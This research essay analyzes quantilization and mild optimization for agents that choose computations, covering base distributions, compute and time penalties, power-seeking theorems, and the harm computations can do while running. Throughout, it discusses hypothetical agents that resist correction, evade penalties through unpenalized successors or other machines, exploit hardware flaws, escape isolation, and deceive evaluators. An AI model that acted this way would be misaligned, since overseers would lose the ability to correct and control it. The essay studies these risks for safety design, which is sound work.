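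A quantilizer seldom replaces its own rule with maximization if its base distribution makes that rare, but *Embedded Agency* points out that it has no special reason to preserve the rule. Small risks can therefore add up over many choices. Suppose the base distribution makes this change once in 100,000 choices. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make it up to 100 times as often, or once in 1,000 choices. Over 1,000 choices, the probability that it has become a maximizer can reach 63%, compared with 1% for the base process. Each choice satisfies the bound, but the change is permanent because a maximizer has no reason to turn itself back into a quantilizer.

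If operators detected and reversed the agent's change into a maximizer after ten choices on average, it would be a maximizer only about 1% of the time. But the quantilizer does nothing to bring about this correction, and a capable maximizer might resist it.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, give another reason for concern. They study agents that can rewrite themselves and that value future rewards less than immediate ones. Let γ be the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. If an agent always chooses options within ε of the best, the value it can lose, measured after t steps of possible self-modification, is up to

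min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)).

The second term is the most that any agent could earn. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss is about 0.03 after 10 steps, 1.7 after 50, and the full 10 after 67. The loss can grow because the agent discounts distant damage. A modification that will do great damage much later may lower today's discounted value by less than 0.01, so the agent may accept it.

A perfect maximizer whose utility function is off by at most ε can lose at most 2ε/(1−γ), or 0.2 in this example, however much time passes. If the goal is nearly right everywhere, then, choosing imperfectly on purpose seems more dangerous than having a slightly wrong goal. Quantilizers, however, are meant for scores that may be badly wrong about a few unusual options. The results show that a small imperfection at each step doesn't guarantee a small loss in the long run, but they describe the worst case,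 for agents that can modify themselves without limit and that nobody corrects.

### A score that favors randomness

Random choice is usually unstable because, under an ordinary utility function, it is never better than the best single option. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, describes an agent that has a reason to keep randomizing. The agent judges each way of choosing by whichever utility function in a set rates it lowest. The set is a way to represent what the post calls an infrafunction.

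Quantilization is the best policy when the agent believes only that the score it sees differs from the true one by at most ε on average under the base distribution. The error could then be very large for a rare option. If the entire error falls on an option with a base probability of 0.01, that option's true score could be 100ε lower than it appears. A policy's worst-case score is therefore its expected score minus ε times the largest ratio of an option's probability under the policy to its base probability.

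In the ten-option example with ε = 0.1, a maximizer has an expected score of 10 and a cost factor of 100, so its worst-case score is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a worst-case score of 8.6 − 1 = 7.6, compared with 7.3 for q = 0.2 and 7.2 for q = 0.05. No other policy does better than 7.6. By this measure, the agent has a clear reason not to become a maximizer, since its score would fall from 7.6 to zero.

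The post also proves that such an agent can stay consistent as it learns. If it updates its set of utility functions in a particular way, it never expects, from its starting point, to do better by adopting a different goal later. However, the update depends on what the agent would have done if events had gone differently. A utility function that the agent satisfies well in other possible histories matters less in the present one, so the agent has to keep track of those histories.

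A critic argues in the comments on the post that the assumption about the average error hides most of the difficulty. If the assumption holds, even an ordinary quantilizer is safe in the relevant sense, because any policy that builds a harmful optimizer must be very unlikely under the base distribution. But simple base distributions do not clearly separate policies that build optimizers from those that don't. In that case, the critic expects policies that build optimizers to make up most of the very top of the ranking, which a strong quantilizer keeps.

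Imitating people may not solve this either, because people also build software agents. Suppose a base distribution gives equal probability to building a quantilizer and building a maximizer, and the maximizer scores higher. An ordinary quantilizer then won't favor building the quantilizer.

The critic suggests defining the set of utility functions over everything that happens, not just over the agent's own choices. An agent that treats unfamiliar situations as possibly very bad would then avoid building a successor that creates them. It might also try to stop people from creating them, since it evaluates an outcome the same way no matter who causes it.

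An agent that chooses computations scores each one by its estimated value. Diffractor's result is therefore a reason to keep quantilizing if those estimates are accurate enough on average under the base distribution. That average has to include computations that launch other optimizers.

### Making the agent pay for thinking

An alternative is to give the agent a utility function that penalizes the computing power used for its own reasoning. Kinniment (2022), in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, applies this idea to agents whose reasoning takes place in the same world they are trying to influence, for example on a physical chip. Such an agent stops searching for the best plan when the penalty for further search would exceed the gain. It still maximizes its total utility but doesn't search as hard for plans.

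Kinniment's example is a machine that prints tickets with random numbers between 0 and 1. The player pays a fixed price for each ticket and can cash in only the highest one. If the best ticket so far is x, another ticket improves on it by (1 − x)²/2 on average. If each ticket costs k, the player should therefore stop once x reaches 1 − √(2k). At a price of 0.02, the threshold is 0.8 and the player buys five tickets on average. At 0.005, the threshold is 0.9 and the player buys ten on average. If the price is above 0.5, even the first ticket isn't worth buying.

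The player in this example is also a quantilizer with q = √(2k), because the ticket it cashes in is a random draw from those above the threshold. If an agent draws plans independently from a trusted distribution in the same way, a penalty on computing gives it the same bound on harm as a quantilizer. The agent also has no reason to give up the stopping rule, since following it maximizes total utility. Kinniment notes that the resulting mildness might be stable by default.

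Whether a penalty on thinking matches a quantilizer depends on the spread of scores. Suppose one plan in ten million is harmful and scores a million points, while the others score between 0 and 1. The chance of finding the harmful plan then adds about 0.1 points to the average gain from each draw, which is five times a penalty of 0.02 points per draw. The penalty limits search only when the agent expects to gain less than that from another draw, so the agent keeps drawing until it finds the harmful plan, after about ten million draws. A quantilizer with q fixed at 0.2 would choose that plan at most once in two million decisions, however high it scored.

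An exhaustive search may take only ten bits to describe but a billion evaluations to run. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 may choose it every time, while an agent penalized for each evaluation would probably reject it. The penalty has little effect on a harmful shortcut that takes one step. But if the base distribution produces that shortcut once in 100 million draws, the same quantilizer runs it at most about once in 100,000.

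A penalty on computing can also fail if it covers only the agent's own computing, because the agent could build a second agent without the penalty to do the work. *Mild optimization* makes the similar point that a sufficiently capable person who wanted to avoid work might build a powerful AI to do it.

Kinniment hopes that mildness would partly protect the penalty from such tricks. An agent that takes the first good enough plan may never look for the loophole. But if the agent has a constant chance of finding the loophole at each step, it will almost certainly do so eventually. To keep the total probability below 1% over 1,000 steps, the chance at each step would have to be about one in 100,000. Even a partial escape reduces the penalty on further thinking, and more thinking makes a complete escape more likely, so the change from mild behavior to maximization could be sudden.

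### Putting a price on time

A time penalty avoids some of the difficulty of counting computations. The agent chooses a plan and a finishing time T, and maximizes

U(T) − λT,

where U(T) depends only on the state of the world at time T, and λ is the price of each unit of time. U has a highest and a lowest possible value, so the agent never has a reason to work for longer than the difference between them divided by λ. If U runs from 0 to 1 and each hour costs 0.01, the limit is 100 hours.

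An agent penalized for each hour of work usually stops long before it has spent years pursuing the last fraction of a percent chance of success. Suppose its task is to paint one car pink. It is certain to fail if it does no work, and each hour of work halves the chance of failure. With a penalty of 0.01 per hour, it would stop after about 6.1 hours with a 98.6% chance of success. With a penalty of 0.001, it would stop after about 9.4 hours with a 99.9% chance.

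A penalty on physical time is harder to evade than one on the number of computations the agent itself runs, because time still passes when the agent hands work to another machine. Physical time is also easier to define than the agent's overall impact on the world. But the penalty doesn't limit how much an agent can compute in an hour. An agent that rents a million processors can search far more plans than one that uses a single processor, and incur the same time penalty. The agent also still picks the best combination of plan and finishing time, so its reasoning may be far from mild.

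The penalty fails if the agent's work continues after T. An agent could spend an hour building a powerful successor that paints the car almost at once and then keeps running to guard the paint. The original agent is penalized for only a short time, and nothing the successor does afterwards affects U(T). One could reward the agent for ensuring that it and all its successors are off at time T, but nobody has a good objective definition of "off". The definition would have to rely on the judgment of humans, whom the agent might mislead, although a short deadline leaves it less time to do so.

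These penalties can also be combined with quantilization. The value of a computation already includes a deduction for the computing power it uses, and designers can make that deduction larger than the computing power is worth. A ten-bit exhaustive search would rank low, and the quantilizer would avoid it. If the penalty has a loophole, such as not counting computing done on another machine, a maximizer would use it at once. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 whose base distribution uses the loophole once in 100,000 choices would use it at most once in 5,000. Designers would have more time to notice the problem, but over thousands of choices the agent could still escape.

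## The first dispute: which base distribution over computations to trust

Researchers disagree about where to find a base distribution over computations that is safe enough to trust. The distribution must rarely produce dangerous computations but still include enough computations that solve hard problems, and meeting either requirement makes the other harder to meet.

### How safe the base distribution has to be

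Suppose a share u of the computations in the base distribution solves the agent's task, and a share c leads to catastrophe. If the operators tolerate a chance of catastrophe of at most e, the cost bound requires q to be at least c/e. But q must also be no larger than u. Otherwise even a perfect score could not fill the top fraction with computations that solve the task. The two limits together are

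c/e ≤ q ≤ u,

and some value of q satisfies both only if c ≤ u × e.

If 1 in 1,000 computations solves the task and the operators tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, then c can be at most 1 in 10 million. At that value, the only acceptable q is 0.001. If c were ten times higher, q would have to be at least 0.01, and at most a tenth of the selected computations would solve the task.

The base process must solve the task at least 10,000 times for every catastrophe it causes, and no choice of q changes that ratio. A task that the base distribution rarely solves therefore needs a safer distribution. The table assumes that e is one in 10,000. The last column shows how many catastrophe-free runs of the base process would establish the limit with 95% confidence.

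| Share that solves the task (u) | Largest acceptable c | Runs needed to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion |

These limits cover a single decision. Operators who tolerate a one in 10,000 chance over 1,000 decisions have to divide the acceptable c by another 1,000.

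The limits also assume the worst case, in which every catastrophic computation ranks at the top. If such computations scored no better than others, quantilizing would not make them more likely. But designers who could be sure of this would have little need for a quantilizer.

### Programs weighted by simplicity

One candidate is the simplicity rule behind the bits argument, which gives a program n bits long a probability of about 2^−n. A designer can define it without any data about people, and it doesn't restrict the agent to human ways of thinking.

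Giving every program the same weight can produce the same distribution as the simplicity rule. Suppose each program is stored in a 1,000-bit string and the computer ignores any bits after the program ends. A program that ends after 20 bits then accounts for one in every 2^20 strings, which is its weight under the simplicity rule.

The safety condition becomes a comparison of program lengths. If the shortest program that solves the task has n bits and the shortest catastrophic one has m bits, then u is roughly 2^−n and c is roughly 2^−m. For c to stay below u/10,000, the catastrophic program must be at least 14 bits longer, which is less than two characters of ordinary text.

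Harmful optimizers could easily be shorter than that. The fixed part of the near-optimal planner in Cohen and colleagues' proof is little more than a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. A program that designs a bridge safely needs the details of the site and all the restrictions that make the design acceptable, but a general optimizer can leave out the restrictions. So c may well be larger than u, in which case no value of q is acceptable.

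Switching programming languages can also change the lengths by as much as the length of a translator between the two languages, which could be thousands of bits. Theorists usually ignore this difference because it stays fixed as programs grow, but it matters when the safety margin is only 14 bits.

### Power-seeking under a uniform distribution

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a more formal reason to distrust equal weights. Its introductory example is a simplified Pac-Man game. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple.

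Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders, and survival leads to the best outcome in the other four. A maximizer therefore stays alive in twice as many cases as it dies, because survival leaves more outcomes open.

A quantilizer with a uniform base distribution over the three outcomes has the same tendency. The table shows how many of the six utility functions make the quantilizer more likely to survive than to die, and how many do the reverse.

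| q | Survival more likely | Death more likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version. Suppose gaining power opens up n times as many outcomes as not gaining it. Then, roughly, at least n times as many of the ways to reassign a utility function's values to outcomes favor the outcomes that power opens up as favor the others. Power here means the ability to reach many different outcomes, which usually requires staying in operation and may require resources. The theorem holds for every value of q, so weaker selection does not avoid the result. It also covers agents that draw k options uniformly and take the best.

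The theorem assumes that the quantilizer's base distribution is uniform over the available "outcome lotteries", the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. Other base distributions can remove the tendency. Suppose the base distribution gives death a probability of 0.98 and each fruit 0.01. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 then dies at least 96% of the time, whatever its utility function. But at q = 0.01 it always takes the best outcome, so it again survives under four of the six utility functions. A distribution that makes power-seeking rare protects people only while q stays well above the base probability of power-seeking.

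Choosing among computations may fit the theorem's assumption better than choosing among simple actions. An agent that presses buttons uniformly at random in a difficult game usually loses early, so it seldom reaches a powerful position. But a planning computation starts from a target and works out how to reach it. If the base distribution is uniform over targets, the agent in effect chooses evenly among outcomes, many of which may be reachable only by gaining power first.

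In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that such theorems show a danger of catastrophe. Power may help with many goals, but it does not follow that an agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help most people achieve their goals, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Thorstad criticizes an earlier theorem that Turner and Tadepalli extend, but many of the objections should apply to the extensions too.

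Thorstad is right that there is a large gap between avoiding a ghost and taking over the world. The theorem also counts utility functions without weighting them by how likely developers are to choose each one, so it gives no estimate of c. But a quantilizer's designer needs evidence that c is very small, and the lack of a proof that uniform distributions are dangerous is not such evidence. The theorem also gives some reason to think they are dangerous.

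### Human reasoning, recorded or imitated

MIRI's example weights actions by how likely a human is to take them, which makes the quantilizer a compromise between a person and a maximizer. If its task is to reduce cancer rates, it is unlikely to do so by making another fatal disease more common, because a person would find that bizarre. Computations could be weighted in the same way, by how likely a person is to reason like that. This would favor looking things up, trying examples and asking colleagues over comparing a billion plans, which nobody can do in their head.

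The advantage of recorded reasoning is that its risks are those of things people actually did. But people tend to write down their conclusions and leave out the dead ends, so the records may not contain the steps an agent would need. They also cover only problems someone has already worked on, so u can be zero for a new one. Even a million recorded lines of reasoning without a catastrophe would show only that c is probably below three in a million. With e at one in 10,000, that bound is low enough only for tasks people solve at least 3% of the time.

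A trained imitator can work on new problems, but it may be bad at them. The post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, though not in the way people do. If it learns to fill in puzzles as a person would, it usually gets them wrong. A quantilizer with this imitator as its base distribution will rarely succeed unless q is very small. If the imitator solves one puzzle in a million, c can be at most one in ten billion.

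A nearly perfect imitator might predict with near certainty what a particular person would do next, which would leave the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. Designers could restore some variety by having the imitator predict what the person would do under slightly different circumstances, such as seeing the options in another order.

Imitation can also raise c. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent can be close to an imitator, and the imitator close to the human, without the agent being close to the human. Suppose a person would never disable a safety system, but the imitator does so once in a million decisions. An agent that copies the imitator exactly will do so just as often, which is infinitely more often than the person.

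Training barely penalizes such an error. After a million human decisions, the evidence favors an otherwise identical imitator that never disables the system by a factor of only about 2.7. If the error happens once in ten million decisions, the limit in the earlier example, the factor is about 1.1. Cohen and colleagues note that even enormous datasets leave gaps, since developers of self-driving cars keep encountering unprecedented road conditions.

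Measuring closeness differently would not necessarily help. If the rule limits only the total probability an agent may move, an allowance of one percentage point lets the agent give a 1% chance to something the imitator would do once in a billion decisions. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those optimal for the agent's flawed objective. A quantilizer caps the ratio of probabilities instead, which limits rare actions much more tightly.

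Two of the same researchers, Cohen and Hutter, nonetheless defend imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They examine six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, and they think all six are mistaken. One argument is that optimal behavior is simple, and another is that a system might behave well in training to deceive its developers.

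The two positions are consistent because an imitator can be safe on its own and still be an unsafe base distribution. Suppose an imitator would choose a catastrophic plan once in a billion decisions. Over a million decisions, it would have a 0.1% chance of doing so. A quantilizer over that imitator with q of one in a million could choose the plan once in 1,000 decisions, which would make a catastrophe almost certain over a million decisions. Evidence that imitators are safe therefore supports quantilizing over them only when q is fairly large.

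Cohen and colleagues propose a cautious imitator that asks for help when plausible explanations of human behavior disagree. This imitator would reduce c, but it would also reduce u, because it avoids any step that one of the plausible explanations rules out. The ratio of c to u is what matters, and lower is better. If caution cut c by a factor of 1,000 and u by a factor of 10, the ratio would fall by a factor of 100.

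Its requests for help also become rarer. The cubes of its probabilities of asking at each step add up to a finite total over all time. The number of steps at which it has at least a 10% chance of asking is therefore at most 1,000 times that total.

One could approximate this imitator by training several models and using the lowest probability any of them gives to each action. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this when a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant explanations. If every model makes the same mistake, the lowest probability is wrong too.

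### Reasoning sampled from a language model

A language model is the easiest of these distributions to sample from, and it may solve many more tasks than a narrower imitator. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes sampling from such a model as a natural way to build a quantilizer. One could prompt the model for the reasoning of a good and extremely capable person with a particular goal.

Thorstad gives some evidence that the worst misunderstandings are unlikely. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which was far from the best model available, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumors to speed up its research. Thorstad argues that models trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge are much less likely to misread a goal this crudely than simple agents trained on one game.

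But this was a single answer to a question. The value of c depends on what a model does over many tasks with real tools, and a few good answers aren't enough to tell whether the risk is one in 100 or one in ten million.

Large-scale testing could help on tasks the model often solves. If it solves half of them, 60,000 runs without a catastrophe would be enough when e is one in 10,000. Developers could run that many in a simulated environment, although the results would hold only if the model behaved the same way outside it. The condition is therefore easiest to meet on tasks where the agent has little need to quantilize, because a plain draw from the model already has a good chance of success.

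Harder tasks require a smaller q, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that the danger then grows along with the ability. With weak selection, a model asked for a biologist's reasoning might imitate a typical expert. Stronger selection could produce the same expert on the best day of their life, someone more capable than any living biologist, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. The deceptive AI might score particularly well because it would be trying to look good.

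The prompt is also a form of selection. Suppose only one in 1,000 of the texts a model would otherwise write shows the reasoning of an extremely capable person. Restricting the model to those texts can make each of them 1,000 times as likely. If the agent then keeps only the top 1%, a text can become 100,000 times as likely as it was before either step. A designer who measured c without the prompt would have to allow for that factor of 100,000.

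One commenter on the post replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that do not imitate anything, in cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs little selection. The commenter said they were never meant to make language models safer, and considered an unsafe training distribution a bigger problem than the trade-off between safety and selection. Internet text includes plans for fraud and sabotage, so a faithful imitation of it will include some too.

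Developers also change a language model after it has learned to predict text. Cohen and colleagues describe leading models as agents trained with reinforcement learning to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original predictor in KL divergence. As *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* explains, an agent that maximizes its score minus γ times this divergence multiplies each option's base probability by e^(score/γ), then rescales the results. If scores run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.05, the probability of the best-scoring text grows by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million, relative to that of the worst.

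A designer who uses the finished model as the base distribution may therefore be starting from one that has already undergone very strong selection. Using the original predictor avoids this but may solve fewer tasks.

Language models may also share a weakness with simplicity-weighted programs. Cohen and colleagues cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs. If so, a language model in an unfamiliar situation may give too much probability to simple behavior, including simple harmful behavior. The silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' Mixtral experiment fits this explanation.

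### A fixed library of bounded routines

Designers could instead write a list of permitted routines and limit what each one may read or change and how long it may run. One routine might look up a fact in a particular database, and another might run tests on a copy of a program. Computer games offer a precedent for such limits. Taylor and colleagues note that developers often limit how far computer opponents can search ahead, so that people enjoy playing against them.

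The main advantage is that people can inspect every routine, which nobody can do with all the programs or texts in an open-ended distribution. c could be extremely low for simple routines, and u could be high on tasks the designers planned for.

However, quantilizing adds little protection here. Suppose the library has 200 routines with equal weights. A quantilizer with q of 1/200 or less always runs the top-ranked routine, so its risk is that routine's chance of causing a catastrophe. The designers have to ensure that this chance is at most one in 10,000 for every routine that might rank first. Safety then depends on their inspection, because quantilizing doesn't reduce the risk from a danger they missed.

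The library may also be less restrictive than it looks. There are about 10^46 ways to choose a sequence of 20 steps from 200 routines. If the routines can store results and repeat earlier steps, some of those sequences may amount to a general search program. Limits on running time and access therefore have to apply to the whole sequence as well as to each routine.

Narrowing the library to a few purposes would reduce this danger, but then it couldn't help with most new problems. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies to decision-makers that designers can redirect toward many different outcomes by changing a goal or some other setting, so it doesn't cover an agent that makes the same choice regardless of its goal. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning methods will become easier to redirect as they become more useful.

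Combining a language model with a library seems more promising than using a library alone. The model could reason through unfamiliar problems, while the library restricts which files, programs and networks any step can use. These restrictions would lower c without relying on the model's good behavior. The designers would still need to know how often the model's reasoning leads to a dangerous final action that the library permits.

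### What counts as one computation

Designers who agree on a type of base distribution can still get different guarantees from it, depending on what they count as a single computation. Suppose a library contains 100 equally weighted routines, one of which is a dangerous search, so the search has a probability of 1%. If a programmer adds 899 versions of the search that differ only in their random seeds, it accounts for 900 of the 999 routines, and its probability rises to about 90%. The cost bound becomes almost worthless, even though the agent can't do anything it couldn't do before.

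The problem comes from giving each entry on the list the same weight. If the 900 versions shared the original 1%, the quantilizer would run a dangerous search as often as before, and the guarantee would not change. A distribution based on how often people start such a search avoids this problem automatically, because relabeling the search doesn't make people run it more often.

Merging several computations into one option can add protection. Suppose the agent chooses among broad categories, such as "read a document" and "run a command", and then draws from the base distribution within the chosen category. If the smallest category has a base probability of 2%, no computation can become more than 50 times as likely as under the base distribution, however small q is. But the agent can no longer pick the best command within a category. If only one command in 1,000 would solve the task, an agent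 that chooses the right category still has a 99.9% chance of failing.

The base distribution also depends on how the designer treats running time. Suppose one computation in 1,000 is a dangerous search that runs for 10,000 seconds, and each of the others runs for ten seconds. A designer might build the base distribution by picking a computation at random from a log, or by checking what a computer is doing at random moments. The second method favors long computations. A designer could also favor short ones by dividing each computation's weight by its running time. The table shows how much difference the choice of method makes.

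| Weight of each computation | Base probability of the search | Largest probability at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to running time | 50% | 100% |
| Equal | 0.1% | 10% |
| Divided by running time | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |

Dividing a program's weight by its running time partly addresses the problem of short programs that start enormous searches. If the ten-bit exhaustive search described earlier needs a billion steps, it becomes a billion times less likely than a one-step program of the same length. Unlike a penalty in the score, this protection does not depend on the score being right.

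Like the penalties on computing, dividing by running time can fail if the search runs on another machine. It also reduces u for problems that only long computations can solve. If the useful computation takes as long as the dangerous one, dividing by running time makes both rarer by the same factor, so the ratio of u to c stays the same.

Designers must also measure c for the same unit that the agent selects. Suppose tests show that a model causes a catastrophe in one of every ten million reasoning steps. That meets the limit in the original example if the agent selects single steps. If it selects whole traces of 1,000 steps, up to one trace in 10,000 may lead to catastrophe, which is 1,000 times the limit.

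## The second dispute: harm done before any action is chosen

Even with a trustworthy base distribution, a designer has to decide which harms to count. The bound that carries over from computations to actions covers only what the agent does after it finishes thinking. But a computation can also do harm while it runs, and some ways of quantilizing require the agent to run thousands of computations to choose one.

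### How running a computation can do harm

The most ordinary case is a computation that uses tools. For example, an agent might test a program to see whether it works, and the program might send real emails to customers before the agent has chosen an action.

A computation can also affect the machine that runs it. *Embedded Agency* points out that a real agent is a physical part of the world, whereas traditional models of decision-making treat it as cleanly separated from its environment. In the 1950s, programmers made a UNIVAC 1 computer hum "Happy Birthday" by running loops of instructions whose results didn't matter. On some modern memory chips, repeatedly reading the same rows can change the data in neighboring rows, and attackers can use this flaw to take control of a computer.

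A computation could also harm the people it simulates. If a detailed enough simulation of a person can be conscious, an agent that simulates how thousands of people would react to terrible news may cause real suffering, even if it never tells anyone the news. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this "mind crime".

Alignment researchers also worry about "daemons", which are unwanted agents that arise inside a computation. *Open question* describes someone who searches for an algorithm that has made good predictions and then relies on it. The algorithm might be an agent that predicts well only because good predictors survive, and it might later give whatever predictions serve its own goals. *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* gives the example of an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It could work out a design itself or simulate an alien civilization and ask for one. The aliens'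 rocket might reach Neptune but also serve the aliens' goals.

That rocket does harm only if someone builds it, so the bound on actions covers it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) describes a more direct threat. An agent that can run any program, and is certain that running programs never has side effects, might simulate a hostile agent that escapes from the simulation. Kosoy calls this a non-Cartesian daemon, because a "Cartesian" agent is one whose thinking is separate from the world.

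Nobody knows how likely daemons are. *Open question* describes them as a real problem for Solomonoff induction, which considers every possible program, but only as a suspected problem for more realistic methods. A simulated agent might also never realize that it could affect the machine. If everything it had observed took place inside the simulation, the simplest explanation of its experience would not include the machine. But harm through tools doesn't require a daemon, so designers have reason to count the harm of running computations even if daemons never occur.

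### What the cost bound covers

The cost bound holds for any non-negative cost, so designers can include this harm in the cost. Let r(c) be the average harm from running computation c, and let s(c) be the average harm from the action that follows. As before, m(c) is the base probability of the computation and n(c) is its probability under the quantilizer. If the agent runs only the computation it selects, then

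Σ n(c) [r(c) + s(c)] ≤ (1/q) Σ m(c) [r(c) + s(c)].

Suppose one run in 100,000 does harm under the base distribution. With q = 1%, the selected computation does harm at most once in 1,000 decisions, even if the score ignores side effects.

Developers do have to measure the base rate correctly. A test that examines only the agent's final actions would miss the emails, so the bound would be calculated from a base rate that is too low.

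### When ranking means running

It is often hard to tell how useful a computation is without running it. If the agent runs every candidate to rank them, each one can do harm even if the agent doesn't select it. Running N independent candidates does N times the base harm on average.

If an agent runs 100 candidate computations, each with a one in 100,000 chance of doing harm, the chance that at least one does harm is about one in 1,000. This equals the limit for a single selected computation. Keeping the best of 100 also multiplies the expected harm from the final action by at most 100. An agent that runs 1/q candidates and keeps the best one therefore still satisfies the original bound on expected harm, even counting the candidates it discards. However, a single selected computation reaches its limit only in the worst case, when the harmful computations rank highest. Running all 100 candidates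 causes 100 times the expected harm of running one, however they rank.

The problem gets worse when the agent tries to rank computations more accurately. A sample of 100 candidates often contains none from the true top 1% of the base distribution. The agent can come closer to an exact quantilizer by drawing more candidates, keeping the best 1% and picking one of those at random. The table shows how this affects the risk.

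| Candidates run | Candidates kept | Chance that the selected one is in the true top 1% | Chance that at least one run does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 88% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 96% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 99% | 63% |

In every row, each computation is at most 100 times as likely to be selected as under the base distribution. The extra runs improve the expected score but not safety. If an agent has to run candidates to rank them, its designer should therefore use best-of-N, which runs as few as q allows.

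Even then, the risk builds up over many decisions. An agent that runs 100 candidates for each of 1,000 decisions has run 100,000 computations, and the chance that at least one did harm is again 63%.

### Improbable programs that still run

Demski raises this problem for recursive quantilization in *Learning Normativity*. A straightforward version of the scheme has to run untrusted hypotheses to evaluate them. Giving a malicious hypothesis a very low probability doesn't help if the system runs it anyway and it exploits a flaw.

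A low base probability protects people only if it also makes a program unlikely to run, so the warning applies most clearly to a system that evaluates every option on a list. Suppose one of 1,000 programs is malicious and has a base probability of one in a billion. An exact quantilizer that runs all 1,000 to find the top 1% will run the malicious one, even though its chance of then selecting that program is at most one in ten million. An agent that draws 100 candidates from the base distribution and runs only those has about a one in ten million chance of running the malicious program.

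Recursive quantilization needs many runs. In the version in *Learning Normativity*, each object comes from three others, so a tree ten levels deep starts from 59,049 objects. If each starting object is used once, with a one in 100,000 chance of doing harm, building a single tree has about a 45% chance of doing harm. Learning from feedback would take many such trees.

Kosoy is more optimistic about running unknown programs. It seems reasonable to Kosoy to assume that most programs have no irreversible harmful side effects. On this view, an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations. How long it survives depends on how often programs are harmful. If one in 100,000 is, the chance that the agent has run at least one harmful program reaches 50% after about 69,000 programs.

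Kosoy acknowledges that some code might exploit the hardware and suggests somewhat randomizing the exact code the agent runs, which "might be related to quantilization". Suppose a million versions of a program compute the same answer, and ten of them happen to trigger a hardware flaw. If the fastest version is one of the ten, an agent that always runs the fastest version triggers the flaw every time. An agent that picks a version at random triggers it once in 100,000 runs on average. Randomizing helps less if the program simulates a hostile agent that is looking for a flaw, because every version simulates the same agent.

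### Predicting the value without running

The agent could instead rank candidates by predicting their value with little compute, then run only the one it selects. It could then compare 10,000 proposals while keeping the risk from running a computation at or below one in 1,000, instead of 9.5%. The usual value of computation is already a prediction of this kind.

The drawback is that predictions can be poor. Suppose the true values of computations follow a bell curve. The top 1% average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. If predictions correlate at only 0.3 with the true values, the top 1% by prediction have true values averaging 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. An agent that ran three random candidates and kept the best would do slightly better, at 0.85, with only three times the base harm.

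The agent that relies on predictions might do anywhere from much less harm than that to 100 times the base harm. It does no more harm than the base distribution if the predicted values are unrelated to harm, but it can reach that maximum if the predictor happens to favor harmful computations. Weak predictions are therefore a good substitute for running candidates only if designers have some reason to think the predictor doesn't favor the harmful ones.

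The predictor is itself a computation, so it must also be safe to run. If each prediction carries a one in a billion risk, 10,000 predictions add a total risk of only one in 100,000. One in a billion is a demanding standard for a language model, because a proposal may contain text that misleads it or gives it new instructions. Simulated minds pose a further difficulty, because a prediction detailed enough to show how a person would react might itself have to simulate that person.

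Someone also has to train the predictor, which usually means running some computations and observing the results. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* discusses favorable cases, such as finite automata, which are machines with a limited number of internal states. If a learner can run an unknown automaton on chosen inputs and see a counterexample whenever its current guess is wrong, it can identify the automaton after a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the automaton's size. If it answers questions with its current guess, the number of mistakes it makes also grows at most polynomially. Programs in general are much harder, because no algorithm can work out every fact about what they do.

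### Isolating the runs

Developers run untrusted software on isolated machines, and an agent could do the same with candidate computations. It might run each one on a computer with no network connection, read the result and wipe the machine. If isolation prevents 99% of the harm, the chance that 10,000 runs do harm falls from 9.5% to about 0.1%.

This assumes that isolation works as well against dangerous computations as it does in tests. The computations most likely to do serious harm may also be the ones most able to escape. Results also have to leave the machine, and a hostile agent inside could use them to mislead whoever reads them.

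Isolation also makes some computations less useful. A computation that needs current prices or a live server can't access them, and a test on a copy may not show how the real system would respond. An agent that selects a computation in isolation and then reruns it with full access also faces the original risk on the second run.

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it, would provide stronger isolation. If the program is encrypted as well, the computer can perform the same sequence of operations whatever the program does, so it would be very hard for the program to exploit the hardware deliberately. However, encrypted computing is far slower than ordinary computing, and its security depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. According to *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, researchers generally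 believe that a version secure against quantum computers is possible, but have not proved it.

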